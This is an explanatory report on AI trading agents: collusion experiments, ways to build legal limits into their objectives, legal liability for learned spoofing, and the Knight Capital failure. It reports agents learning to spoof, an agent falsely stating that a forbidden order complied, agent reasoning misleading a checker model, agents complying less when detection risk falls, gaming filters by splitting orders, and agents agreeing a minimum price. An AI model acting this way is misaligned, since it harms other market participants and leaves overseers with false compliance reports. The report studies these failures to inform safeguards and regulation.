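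These results also complicate efforts to detect collusion, because Struski and colleagues' agents often traded at prices that differed from the competitive price without any sign of a cartel.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Language models improved prices in Ross and colleagues' simulation, where they replaced noise traders and received an estimate of the asset's value. They performed worse than people in Struski and colleagues' market, where each agent had to work out the price from other traders' offers. The two results are compatible, because a model could easily do better than a noise trader and still do worse than a person.

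The difference between the Federal Reserve experiment and the false-commentary test comes from where the agents got their information. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate signal with a 30% chance of being wrong. If 11 agents follow separate signals, the majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time. If all 11 receive the same signal, they will be wrong together 30% of the time, and adding more agents won't help. The false commentary worked like a shared signal. The agents in that test didn't need to copy each other to sell together, so a reluctance to follow the crowd would not have protected the market.

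In the fund experiment, however, the agents did not agree despite sharing information. Agents could simply do what the false commentary told them to, whereas the fund's rules left them to guess how others would behave. Anand and colleagues found the most disagreement where several guesses were reasonable. The Q-learners did not have to guess because they learned only from past payoffs, and the shared defaults pushed them in the same direction.

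The age of the models may also matter. Hansen and Lee's models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest no longer made the mistake with colours. If newer models have fewer peculiar weaknesses but respond more alike to the same news, mixing models will protect less than the colour experiment suggests.

The experiments also leave out differences between customers, an important source of variety. Ross and colleagues' market simulations used one language model at a time and gave every agent the same starting portfolio. Customers of a retail platform hold different assets and write different instructions, which should make their agents' orders less alike. But a platform can also push its agents towards the same trades. Barton and colleagues' agents, for example, favoured assets on a list of the three biggest risers.

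## Can legal limits and public goals be built into the objective?

Most of the agents in these experiments had profit as their only objective, which did not discourage them from harming other traders. A designer can try to change that in four ways: subtract a penalty from the reward after each breach of a rule, remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, train the agent on the rules themselves, or have separate software check its orders. All four work best for limits that a computer can check, such as a cap on how much of a portfolio is in shares. Manipulation and insider trading are harder to check, and a public goal such as a stable market is even harder.

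### When breaking the rule is worth the fine

Suppose a breach earns an agent $10,000. The fine is $1,000,000, but the authorities detect only 0.5% of breaches. The expected fine is 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000, so an agent that maximises expected profit gains $5,000 from each breach and will break the rule whenever it can. To deter it:

detection rate × fine > profit from the breach

If the authorities catch 0.5% of breaches, the fine would have to be more than $2,000,000 to make a breach that earns $10,000 unprofitable on average. If the fine is $1,000,000, they would have to catch more than 1% of breaches. If the agent can double its position and earn $20,000 from a breach, both thresholds double.

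Real fines are also a poor training signal because they can arrive years after the trade. Even if each fine came immediately, the agent would on average break the rule about 200 times, earning $2 million, before it was first fined.

A designer can choose a different penalty for training, where a simulator can check every trade. If the simulator detects every breach, any penalty above $10,000 is enough to deter them. If it detects only half of them, the penalty must exceed $20,000. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of lawful trades, which earn $100 each on average, any penalty above $10,000 makes lawful trading unprofitable too. In that case, no penalty can stop the breaches without also stopping the lawful trades.

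Similar problems occur in other learning systems. According to *CSPO* (2026), penalties often have to be large or tailored to the problem, which can make learning noisier and the agent too cautious. In a deep-learning experiment in *Position* (2025), no penalty across six orders of magnitude hit the required target. Among the penalties that kept the system within the limit, the one that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the penalty during training reached 84%.

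*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same investment task. Each day, an agent divided its money among ten funds that held shares, bonds or commodities. It had to follow six rules whose limits changed with the state of the market. For example, shares had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could always comply. The agents trained on data from 2005 to 2020, and the test ran from 2021 to May 2026.

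| Method | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rules, market state hidden | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 |
| No rules, market state shown | 97.9% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Rules built into training | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Simple allocation, corrected before trading | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

The agent with a penalty still broke a rule on a third of days. Shares did well during the test, so holding too many often earned more than the penalty took away. The table includes only one size of penalty, and a heavier one might have reduced the breaches further.

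### Removing the forbidden action

A hard constraint prevents the agent from choosing a forbidden action, however much that action would earn. In Yıldız and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the software converted the agent's output into positive weights that added up to 100%, so the agent could not borrow or bet on falling prices.

Blocking unlawful orders avoids the trade-off between profit and fines only if the software can recognise a breach from the orders themselves. It can easily enforce a limit of 500 shares per order. But an overpriced purchase may be an honest mistake or part of a scheme to raise a benchmark, depending on which contracts the firm holds. An order to buy before a merger may be lawful or insider trading, depending on what the agent knew.

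Spoofing depends on the sequence of actions. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gives an example with eight actions. A trader who buys shares, posts three more buy orders below the best price, sells the shares and then cancels the three orders appears to be spoofing. The same eight actions in a different sequence can be innocent. A designer could prevent this kind of spoofing by not letting the agent cancel orders, but honest market makers also have to cancel orders when prices move.

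*Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, an older study by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, gave agents explicit moral rules to apply to each trade. The agents first worked out which trades were possible, profitable and moral. They preferred profitable trades that were moral under their rules, and otherwise accepted profitable trades that were not immoral under any rule. In the simulation, two of these agents traded alongside eight that followed only price trends, with ten random traders for each asset.

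The ethical agents most often traded Legrand, an electrical equipment company with an environmental label. They never traded EDF, the French energy company, because it produces nuclear power. Nuclear power was acceptable under one rule because it limits climate change, but unacceptable under another because it is not renewable, and failing a single rule was enough to block a trade. The ban also covered selling, so an agent that started with EDF shares had to keep them. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the rules cost in profit or how many such agents would affect a market. An advantage of this design is that the owner can see exactly which rule blocked a trade.

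### Training an agent on the rules

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested training agents to respect the market's rule book. The idea was based on Anthropic's 2022 work, in which a language model criticises its own answers against a written "constitution" of principles and learns to improve them. Regulators or trading venues could require firms to use their rule books in this way, but Hall was unsure whether this was necessary, because firms' managers are already responsible for compliance.

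This approach can cover rules that nobody can write as code, but it depends on the agent applying what it has read. The language models that Luo and colleagues tested had the trading rules in their prompts but had not been trained on them, and they still placed orders that broke the rules. In one session, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4% and that the rules barred trades more than 10% above the previous close. It then tried to sell 900 shares at the forbidden price and wrote that the order complied.

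Hall also wanted firms to test whether an agent values compliance or just avoids being caught. One way may be to vary the risk of detection, as Onyame and colleagues did in their insider-trading experiment. Single agents traded on the tip about half as often when the risk was high as when it was low, so that risk seems to have accounted for a good part of their compliance. Later training can also weaken what an agent has learned, so Hall advised managers to keep reinforcing the rules.

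When the rules are formulas, a designer can train on them directly. At each step, Yıldız and colleagues' software samples eight portfolios that the agent might choose and estimates the probability P that such a portfolio satisfies all six rules. Training then minimises:

ordinary training loss − w × ln P

The second part is zero when the agent is certain to comply and grows without limit as P approaches zero. It is separate from the reward, so the agent never learns that later profit can make up for a breach. But the two parts still compete during training, and increasing the weight w stopped reducing breaches once they had fallen to about 5% of days.

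The remaining breaches tended to come during crises, when the agent broke a rule on 25% of days, typically because it was slow to sell shares. But its breaches were usually small, with a median of 4.6 percentage points of the portfolio, compared with about 20 for agents trained without the rules.

An agent can also comply fully without doing what the rules were meant to achieve. When Yıldız and colleagues loosened the rules enough for one portfolio to satisfy them in every state of the market, breaches fell to zero, so a compliance report would have shown no problem. But the agent had found a portfolio that was always allowed, and it hardly changed that portfolio in a crisis. Its holding of shares differed by only about one percentage point between states, compared with 26 points under the original rules.

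### Checking orders before they reach the market

A filter is separate software that rejects or changes an order after the agent has chosen it. It needs an accurate record of the account and the rules in a form it can check. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the filter blocked every order that broke one of its rules, whatever the agent had written about the order.

If an agent's objective conflicts with the filter, the result can be a portfolio that nobody chose. Without rules in training, Yıldız and colleagues' agent held an average of 68% in shares during crises. A filter would have had to cut that to 30% and move the other 38% of the portfolio elsewhere. An agent that learns with the filter in place may find its gaps, for example by splitting a large order if the filter checks each order separately. Yıldız and colleagues consider a filter essential in real use, but they argue that it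 works better on an agent that has already learned the rules, because it has less to correct. Their table has no result for that combination. Its last row shows a fixed, equal split of the money, adjusted to fit the rules, which had a higher return and Sharpe ratio than their trained agent.

A language model can check rules that are hard to code, but the trading agent's reasoning may mislead it. Luo and colleagues showed Claude Fable 128 forbidden orders from recorded trading sessions. It approved 8 when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the agent's reasoning. An instruction to check each rule explicitly cut the 19 to 2. The effect of showing the reasoning was not statistically clear for the other three models, but withholding it from the checker takes no extra work.

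### Teaching an agent not to spoof

Byrd tested whether a learned filter could also guide an agent's training. The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program and trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of 20 actions. On about half a million new sequences, the network missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

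Next, Byrd replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learning agent rewarded only for profit. It could buy, sell, post buy orders below the best price and cancel them. After ten simulated days of practice, it had learned to spoof without being told to. However, Byrd had chosen those actions after confirming that a fixed spoofing strategy could use them to profit.

Byrd then used the detector in two ways. The first method multiplied any profit by one minus the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The second used the detector to score each possible action before the agent chose, making the agent less likely to pick actions that looked like spoofing.

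| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's daily profit | Daily loss per order-book trader |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cannot post or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| All actions, profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Detector reduces the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Detector guides the choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The last column is an average for nine of the ten order-book traders, leaving out the one closest to the exchange.

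Both kinds of guidance greatly reduced behaviour that the detector recognised as spoofing, and the guided agents still made about 50 times as much as the restricted agent. Byrd concludes that they stayed profitable without spoofing. But the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the restricted agent. The guided agents may have found a lawful way to profit from these traders, or a way to mislead them that the detector didn't recognise. The detector had learned from one hand-written strategy, and Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises.

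Reducing the reward also leaves some incentive to spoof. If the detector gave a $61,764 spoofing profit a score of 0.9, the agent would still receive $6,176, about 15 times what the restricted agent earned without spoofing.

### Training for the health of a market

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) trained a language model on a score for what happens to the whole market. They studied markets for goods, not financial assets. In one, five firms sold the same product, which cost them $1 a unit, and consumers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until 87% went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT 5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

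The score averages four measures, each between 0 and 1:

score = ¼ × (stability + integrity + welfare + profitability)

Stability is high when few firms go bankrupt and prices are steady. Integrity measures how well buyers avoid fraudulent sellers in a second market, for used cars. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the original. Its overall score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models they compared. In the product market, the trained firms kept their prices up, and the survival rate of their untrained rivals rose from zero to 68%. In the car market, training raised the detection of fraudulent sellers only from 88% to 92%.

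These results show that training can make an agent's behaviour better for other firms, but the benefit to consumers is doubtful. Prices settled near $2, twice the cost of a unit, and the score's "welfare" measure counts how many firms survive, not what consumers pay. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, prices at twice the cost were a sign of cartel-like behaviour. Although firms need to cover their overheads, and prices were even higher when only one firm survived, an agent trained on this score has no reason to lower its price once the market is stable.

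### Who would pay for a public goal

Hall's proposal was mainly about following existing rules. Breeden raised the more ambitious possibility of including public policy goals in agents' objectives, which simulations could explore, but did not propose a formula. The simplest formula would be profit minus a penalty for harm to the market, which requires the agent to measure that harm.

Price movement is easy to measure, but it isn't always harmful. When an asset's value rises by $1, its price should rise too. Suppose each of the two informed traders in Kyle's market also pays a penalty based on the price move multiplied by their total order:

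reward₁ = x₁ × [ v − λ × (x₁ + x₂) ] − κ × λ × (x₁ + x₂)²

If both traders maximise this reward, each orders v/[(3 + 4κ)λ]. With κ = 0, this is the competitive order, v/(3λ). With κ = ¼, it is v/(4λ), the order a cartel would choose. Before the penalty is subtracted, the traders then earn as much as a cartel would, and the price reflects less of the news than under competition. Neither trader has to punish the other for trading more, because doing so would lower the other's own reward. If the penalty exists only in the software, the firms keep the extra profit and other traders pay for it.

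In other cases, the burden would fall on the agent's own client. In the Almgren and Chriss example, selling the shares evenly disturbs the price less than selling half of them in the first hour, but it makes the client's cost much less certain. A client may accept that risk for a lower expected cost, but probably not to benefit strangers.

An agent could instead measure only its own effect on the market, at least in a simulator that can run the same day with and without its orders. This would still miss harm that agents cause together. For example, several similar agents may each find that their own orders move the price towards fundamental value, even though their combined orders push the price past it.

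### Restraint among rivals

A firm that holds back from selling while others sell can lose money without helping the market much. Suppose ten firms each own 1,000 shares priced at $100, and each sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by $1. If all ten sell at once, they receive $95 a share on average and the price ends at $90. If one firm holds back, the price still falls to $91. That firm is then $4,000 worse off than if it had sold with the others, and it has prevented only a tenth of the fall. It comes out ahead if the price recovers to more than $95, but a firm trading with borrowed money may not be able to wait.

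Karten and colleagues' experiments with a product market suggest that competition makes restraint harder to sustain. Before training any model, they instructed some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When each consumer saw only one firm's price, instructing three of the five firms was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less. When consumers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt even if all five had the instructions. Exchanges are closer to the market where consumers compare prices, because orders trade at the best available price.

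A public goal would therefore probably have to apply to every firm in a market, which could make their agents more alike. In Yıldız and colleagues' experiment, returns across five training runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of more than 50 percentage points without rules and about 6 points with the rules in training. Some of that reduction is because the agents took less risk, but they were also all following the same limits.

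Shared limits can also make agents sell at the same time. The rule-trained agents held an average of 49% in shares in rising markets and 23% in crises. If funds worth $100 billion followed that strategy and used the same signal to identify a crisis, they would have to sell $26 billion of shares when the signal changed from a rising market to a crisis. That is more than six times the futures sale that set off the 2010 flash crash, although that sale took 20 minutes and the funds could spread theirs over a day. Giving firms different limits would spread out the selling, but the clients of whichever firm had to sell last would get the worst prices.

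## Who is liable when an agent breaks the rules and nobody intended it?

An agent can't go to prison or pay a fine, so the law has to hold a person or a company responsible. In the United States, that usually means proving what someone intended when the orders went out. The European Union also prohibits orders likely to mislead other traders, whatever the sender intended.

Suppose a firm tells an agent to maximise profit. The firm tests it in good faith on replays of old prices, in which a misleading order can't attract anyone, and finds nothing wrong. In the live market, the agent learns to post an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99, sell 200 shares at $10.01 to the traders this attracts, and cancel the large order. This brings in $4 more than honestly selling the 200 shares at $9.99. The agent does this 500 times a day for 50 days and makes an extra $100,000.

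| Legal route | What the authority must prove | Is the firm liable? |
|:---|:---|:---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel the order when placing it | Probably not |
| US anti-fraud rules for shares and futures | A manipulative act, with intent or recklessness | Probably not, unless it ignored warnings |
| US duty to supervise, for registered futures firms | Inadequate supervision | Only if its supervision was poor |
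| EU administrative ban on manipulation | Orders likely to mislead | Probably |
| EU criminal law | Serious, intentional manipulation | Probably not |

### What an American authority would have to prove

If the agent traded futures, the obvious charge would be spoofing, which section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC, which regulates futures, interpreted this to require more than recklessness. Software has no state of mind in law. The law normally attributes employees' state of mind to their company, but in this case no employee knew about the orders.

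Intent is easier to prove when someone had to ask for the strategy. In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with an algorithm, after its programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. By contrast, the example firm's files contain only an instruction to maximise profit and clean test results.

For shares, Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits trading that moves a price in order to induce others to trade. Rule 10b-5 prohibits manipulative and deceptive schemes more generally, and most federal appeals courts accept recklessness in place of intent. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 sets a similar standard for futures. But recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care despite a known or obvious danger, so a firm that tested its agent honestly would probably not be found reckless.

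Rauterberg (2025) argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that authorities may struggle to prove the manipulative act as well as the state of mind. The argument draws on simulations of benchmark manipulation run with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. An agent that overpays for shares to raise a benchmark makes no false statement, and all its trades are real. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and colleagues, 2018) describes a sharp split among federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

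The firm's defence gets weaker once it has reason to suspect a problem. If the exchange asks about the cancelled orders on day 10 and the firm leaves the agent running, a prosecutor can argue that the firm was reckless from then on. About $80,000 of the gain came after that date. Because suspicion weakens their defence, firms have a reason not to look too closely. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the firm suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it.

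A language-model agent might write in its log that it is posting an order to mislead other traders. That entry would be strong evidence against an employee who read it and did nothing, but it would not prove that the firm intended to mislead anyone. A court should be cautious about treating the log as an account of what the agent was doing, because in Tran and Yu's experiments most of the models that wrote about retaliation never retaliated.

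Some American rules don't require intent. Under Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, the SEC can act against a negligent practice that works as a fraud on buyers. The SEC might use this rule on behalf of the traders who bought at $10.01, but it would be harder to use if the agent had misled sellers instead. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise the handling of accounts diligently, and Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price*, discusses applying failure-to-supervise claims to automated trading. But not every trading firm has to register, and an agent's misbehaviour doesn't by itself prove poor supervision.

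### The European test

Under Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014), an order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Article 12(2)(c) specifically includes cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies, and Article 15 prohibits manipulation and attempts at it.

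A European regulator could therefore build most of its case from the exchange's records. They would show that, 25,000 times, the agent's order made the number of shares wanted at $9.99 look five times as large, other traders then bought, and the order disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a doctoral thesis on EU law, points out that this administrative offence does not require intent, only a likely distortion. The distortion can be very brief, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that an abnormal price need not last for any particular time.

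The firm could escape liability by showing that it had legitimate reasons for the orders and that they followed a market practice the national regulator had formally accepted. The regulator also has to use judgement, because the warning signs listed in Annex I of the European Union regulation are not proof by themselves. They include orders that change the appearance of the order book and are cancelled before they trade, but honest market makers cancel orders too. Azzutti therefore expects that authorities will typically still have to examine the motives behind an algorithm's trading, or at least show negligence.

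National law can also make liability depend on fault. According to Azzutti, Italy does this for administrative liability, so a firm that tested its agent carefully might have a defence there that it would lack in another member state.

It is less clear which individuals would be liable. Article 12(4) extends the ban to people who take part in a company's decision to carry out the prohibited conduct. In the example, people decided to launch the agent, but nobody decided to mislead other traders. If launching it counts as the relevant decision, an executive could be liable for a strategy they had never heard of. Otherwise, regulators could fine only the firm. That fine could still be large, because Article 30 requires the maximum fine for manipulation by a company to be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

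A criminal conviction would be much harder to obtain. The EU's criminal directive on market abuse covers serious, intentional manipulation, for which the maximum prison sentence must be at least four years. Azzutti adds that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct actually affected the market. Article 8 of the directive makes a company liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit the offence for its benefit. But an agent is not legally a person, so prosecutors would probably still need to find a guilty human.

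### Price-fixing without an agreement

European cartel law focuses less on effects. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", which require some form of coordination. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. If two firms' agents independently learn to place smaller orders, neither law clearly applies, even if each agent punishes the other for trading more.

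Goldstein argues that rules based on communication and intent may not fit algorithms, but doesn't propose a replacement. Banning profits above the competitive level would require regulators to know that level. Researchers can calculate it in a simulated market, but in a real one, a change in the amount of uninformed trading can make the same strategy look competitive or collusive, as it did for one of Tran and Yu's language models.

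Agents that can write to each other might make the missing agreement themselves. In Andon Labs' vending-machine game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and its rivals accepted. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. If courts applied the same reasoning to competition law, two firms could be parties to a cartel that no employee had discussed.

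### Is a misleading order just a bluff?

Some people would say the agent in the example did nothing wrong. Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, compare trading to poker. Bluffing is fair because the rules allow it and players who know the rules still choose to play, but few people would knowingly play against someone who could read marked cards, so using them secretly is unfair.

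Traders already hide their plans in ways that most people accept. A fund may split a sale of 10,000 shares into small orders because rivals would otherwise try to infer from its orders how much it has left to sell. Cooper and colleagues conclude that even intentional deception should not count as misconduct by itself. They think a high-frequency trader's duty is to act prudently and to send messages that others can respond to. They also worry that complicated rules encourage firms to lobby for versions that favour them, since a small change to a rule can affect millions of trades a day.

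This is a better defence of some spoofing than it may seem, because anyone could have sold shares to the agent at $9.99 while its large order was waiting. The agent therefore took a risk, as a poker player does by betting on a weak hand. The argument fails if the agent cancels the order too quickly for anyone to sell to it.

But Cooper and colleagues' comparison with poker assumes that the players know and accept the rules. Current rules prohibit spoofing, so traders who rely on the order book have not agreed to that kind of bluff. If the law allowed spoofing, they would pay less attention to waiting orders, and honest orders would become less informative too. A fund that splits a sale into smaller orders withholds information, but it wants every order to trade, whereas a spoofer signals demand with orders it hopes will not be filled.

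Clearer boundaries would help with strategies that are harder to classify. For example, Wellman's imaginary arbitrage agent might create price gaps by designing new financial instruments. That could be a useful service or part of an abusive scheme, and the agent can't distinguish the two using only an instruction to maximise profit.

### Judging conduct by its effect

One remedy is to rely less on intent and more on what the orders do to the market. Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation for the EU. The change would be larger in the United States. Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein report in *Revolution in Manipulation Law* that the CFTC won only one manipulation case in 37 years under its old intent-based test.

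Suppose authorities notice 20% of schemes like the one in the example. Of those they notice, they can prove 5% under an intent test and 80% under an effect test. The chance of a penalty is then 1% under the intent test and 16% under the effect test. To make a $100,000 gain unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed $10 million under the intent test, but only $625,000 under the effect test. Either fine can give the firm a reason to test and monitor its agent more carefully, though neither could have deterred a choice to spoof, because the firm never made one.

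The main objection is that honest trading also moves prices and can mislead people. In Cartea and colleagues' model, an agent trying to fill its large order and one that isn't can send exactly the same sequence of orders. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues support the lower standards of proof in the CFTC's newer rules, but warn that rules this broad are open to abuse. A market maker that fears an accusation every time it cancels an order may quote wider spreads or trade less.

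The best reply is to reduce the penalty along with the burden of proof. Rauterberg favours moving from severe punishment of deliberate wrongdoing towards milder sanctions for a wider range of harmful strategies. An order to change the software and return the profit would harm an innocent firm much less than a finding of fraud would. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues also want regulators to use statistical tests to separate manipulation from ordinary trading, although these tests will still produce errors when the two look alike.

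### A duty to take reasonable steps

Another approach would make firms liable for careless design or supervision. The *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, a 2023 US Senate bill that did not become law, came close to this. Section 7 would have treated anyone who deployed an AI model as having whatever state of mind the securities laws require, for everything the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written policies. Rauterberg reads the clause as either a negligence rule or strict liability with a defence of reasonable care.

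In the example, the SEC would no longer have to find an employee who intended to spoof. It would have to prove what the agent did, and the dispute would then be over how the firm tested and supervised it.

It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable when nobody can predict the agent's strategy. After the agent breaks a rule, the test that would have caught the problem often looks obvious. A court might blame a firm for failing to foresee something new, or excuse a careless firm because it had extensive written policies.

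Learning agents have arrived at spoofing in simulated markets, so a firm can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The firm in the example used only replays, which can't reveal spoofing. It acted in good faith, but a court might reasonably decide that it had not done enough. If an agent found a new way to mislead the market, its owner would have a much better defence.

Another weakness of the 2023 clause is that it would make a careless firm as liable as one that broke the law directly, so skipping a test could carry the same penalties as deliberate fraud. That fits poorly with Rauterberg's case for milder sanctions.

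Senators Warner and Kennedy introduced a new *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in August, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. According to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on matters such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. The bill would also clarify that using AI doesn't exempt firms from securities laws. PRIA doesn't mention a clause on state of mind. Without one, a firm could still argue that nobody had the intent that existing laws require.

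### Strict liability for the firm

Under strict liability, the firm would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its agent will manipulate the market and cost other traders $5 million, and a $200,000 simulator that reacts to the agent's orders would cut that chance to 2%. The simulator would reduce the expected harm by $400,000, so a reasonable firm would buy it. Under a negligence rule, the firm would then owe nothing if the agent manipulated the market anyway, and other traders would bear the remaining expected loss of $100,000.

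If the agent's lawful trading is expected to earn $60,000 after the cost of testing, the firm will launch it under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, where the expected compensation is larger than the profit. A negligence rule affects how carefully the firm tests, while strict liability also affects whether it uses the agent at all.

Strict liability can also block useful agents. If this agent would save customers $70,000 through narrower spreads, its total benefit would be $130,000, more than the expected harm. The firm still wouldn't launch it, because the firm would pay for all the harm and receive less than half the benefit. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the firm could charge customers for part of their savings or buy insurance, and that it knows more about the agent than the victims do. This reply is weaker for market makers, because rivals may prevent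 them from charging more.

Strict liability also works only if the authorities catch the agent and the firm can pay. If they catch one scheme in ten and the firm pays only for the harm that scheme caused, its expected cost falls from $100,000 to $10,000 and the launch becomes profitable again. A firm with $20 million of capital can lose no more than that, even if its agent does $400 million of damage. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav finds that each standard of liability falls short in automated markets and argues for structural reforms as well.

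### Making a named manager responsible

A regulator can also require the firm to name a senior manager who answers for the agent. Britain already has a general version of this. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act, regulators can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that person's area and the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. In the example, the regulator would examine what the manager knew about the agent, which tests they demanded and how quickly they stopped it, and would not have to establish who decided to mislead other traders.

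The manager's duty is to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee the result. This limits the risk that the manager becomes a scapegoat, though an executive responsible for dozens of agents still can't understand everything each has learned, and may respond by collecting signatures from staff. A manager who lacks the information or authority to control an agent also has a strong personal reason to refuse to approve it.

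Cosme (2019), in *Regulating High-Frequency Trading*, argues for individual criminal liability. Prison may deter a trader who plans to spoof, but it would be a harsh punishment for a manager's honest mistake. Reserving prison for intentional crimes would do little about a strategy that the agent learned unasked.

### When the owner is an ordinary customer

All these remedies are easier to apply to a trading firm than to a retail customer. If a customer connects someone else's language model to a brokerage account, the developer trained the model, the customer writes the goal, and the broker sends the orders to the market. The 2023 bill would have covered anyone who deploys a model "directly or indirectly", which seems to include the customer, who is the least able of the three to test for spoofing. An effect-based rule has the same problem, because the Market Abuse Regulation applies to private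 individuals too.

Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which eight members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC whether existing law is sufficient for autonomous trading agents. They pointed to disclosures that platforms might not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. A broker can reasonably say that it didn't choose the strategy, but it can spot thousands of cancelled orders much more easily than the customer can.

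Developers' liability is harder to determine because a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and its developer may never see the trading instructions. But if the same model misleads markets for many unrelated customers, the cause is more likely to be its training than their prompts. The 2023 bill would have stopped developers from using contracts to waive civil liability for design defects that led to securities violations. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The proposal doesn't concern trading, but it would divide responsibility along similar lines.

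### No test case yet

As of early December 2026, no public enforcement action or court ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern manipulation or collusion that a learning trading agent learned on its own. The legal predictions above are therefore based on statutes, cases about people and conventional algorithms, and agents' behaviour in simulated markets.

An American firm accused of spoofing would have a strong incentive to argue that its agent had learned the strategy without anyone's knowledge, because that could defeat the charge. No firm has raised this defence in a public case, but this is only weak evidence that the problem is still rare, because a firm might make the argument privately and settle before a court rules on it.

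## What must a firm do before and while an agent trades?

Liability rules mostly apply after damage has occurred, but a firm also has duties before and while its software trades. These include testing the software, limiting the orders it can send, watching it and being able to stop it. Regulators wrote most of these duties for programs that follow fixed rules. Knight Capital's trading loss on 1 August 2012 involved such a program and shows what each duty is for.

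### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, the firm was updating the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The new code also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

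Power Peg originally used a counter to track the shares a customer had received, and it stopped sending orders once the customer had them all. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone turned it on.

| When | What happened | What could have limited the damage |
|:---|:---|:---|
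| From 27 July | A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff received 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them | Treating the e-mails as alerts |
| From 9:30 | The eighth server kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled | Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
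| Around the opening | Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit | A limit that blocked further orders automatically |
| While the orders continued | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too | Clear instructions on when to disconnect the router |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million, slightly more than the figure Kumar gives. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The screen staff were watching didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

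An automatic cap on positions would work just as well for a learning agent, because it applies whether the orders come from forgotten code or from a strategy the agent taught itself. Some other safeguards would be less useful. A second technician can check that a server has the approved code, but a learning agent can change its behaviour while its code stays the same. Knight could also have compared the router's orders with its customers' orders, but an agent that decides for itself what to buy has no customer orders to compare with.

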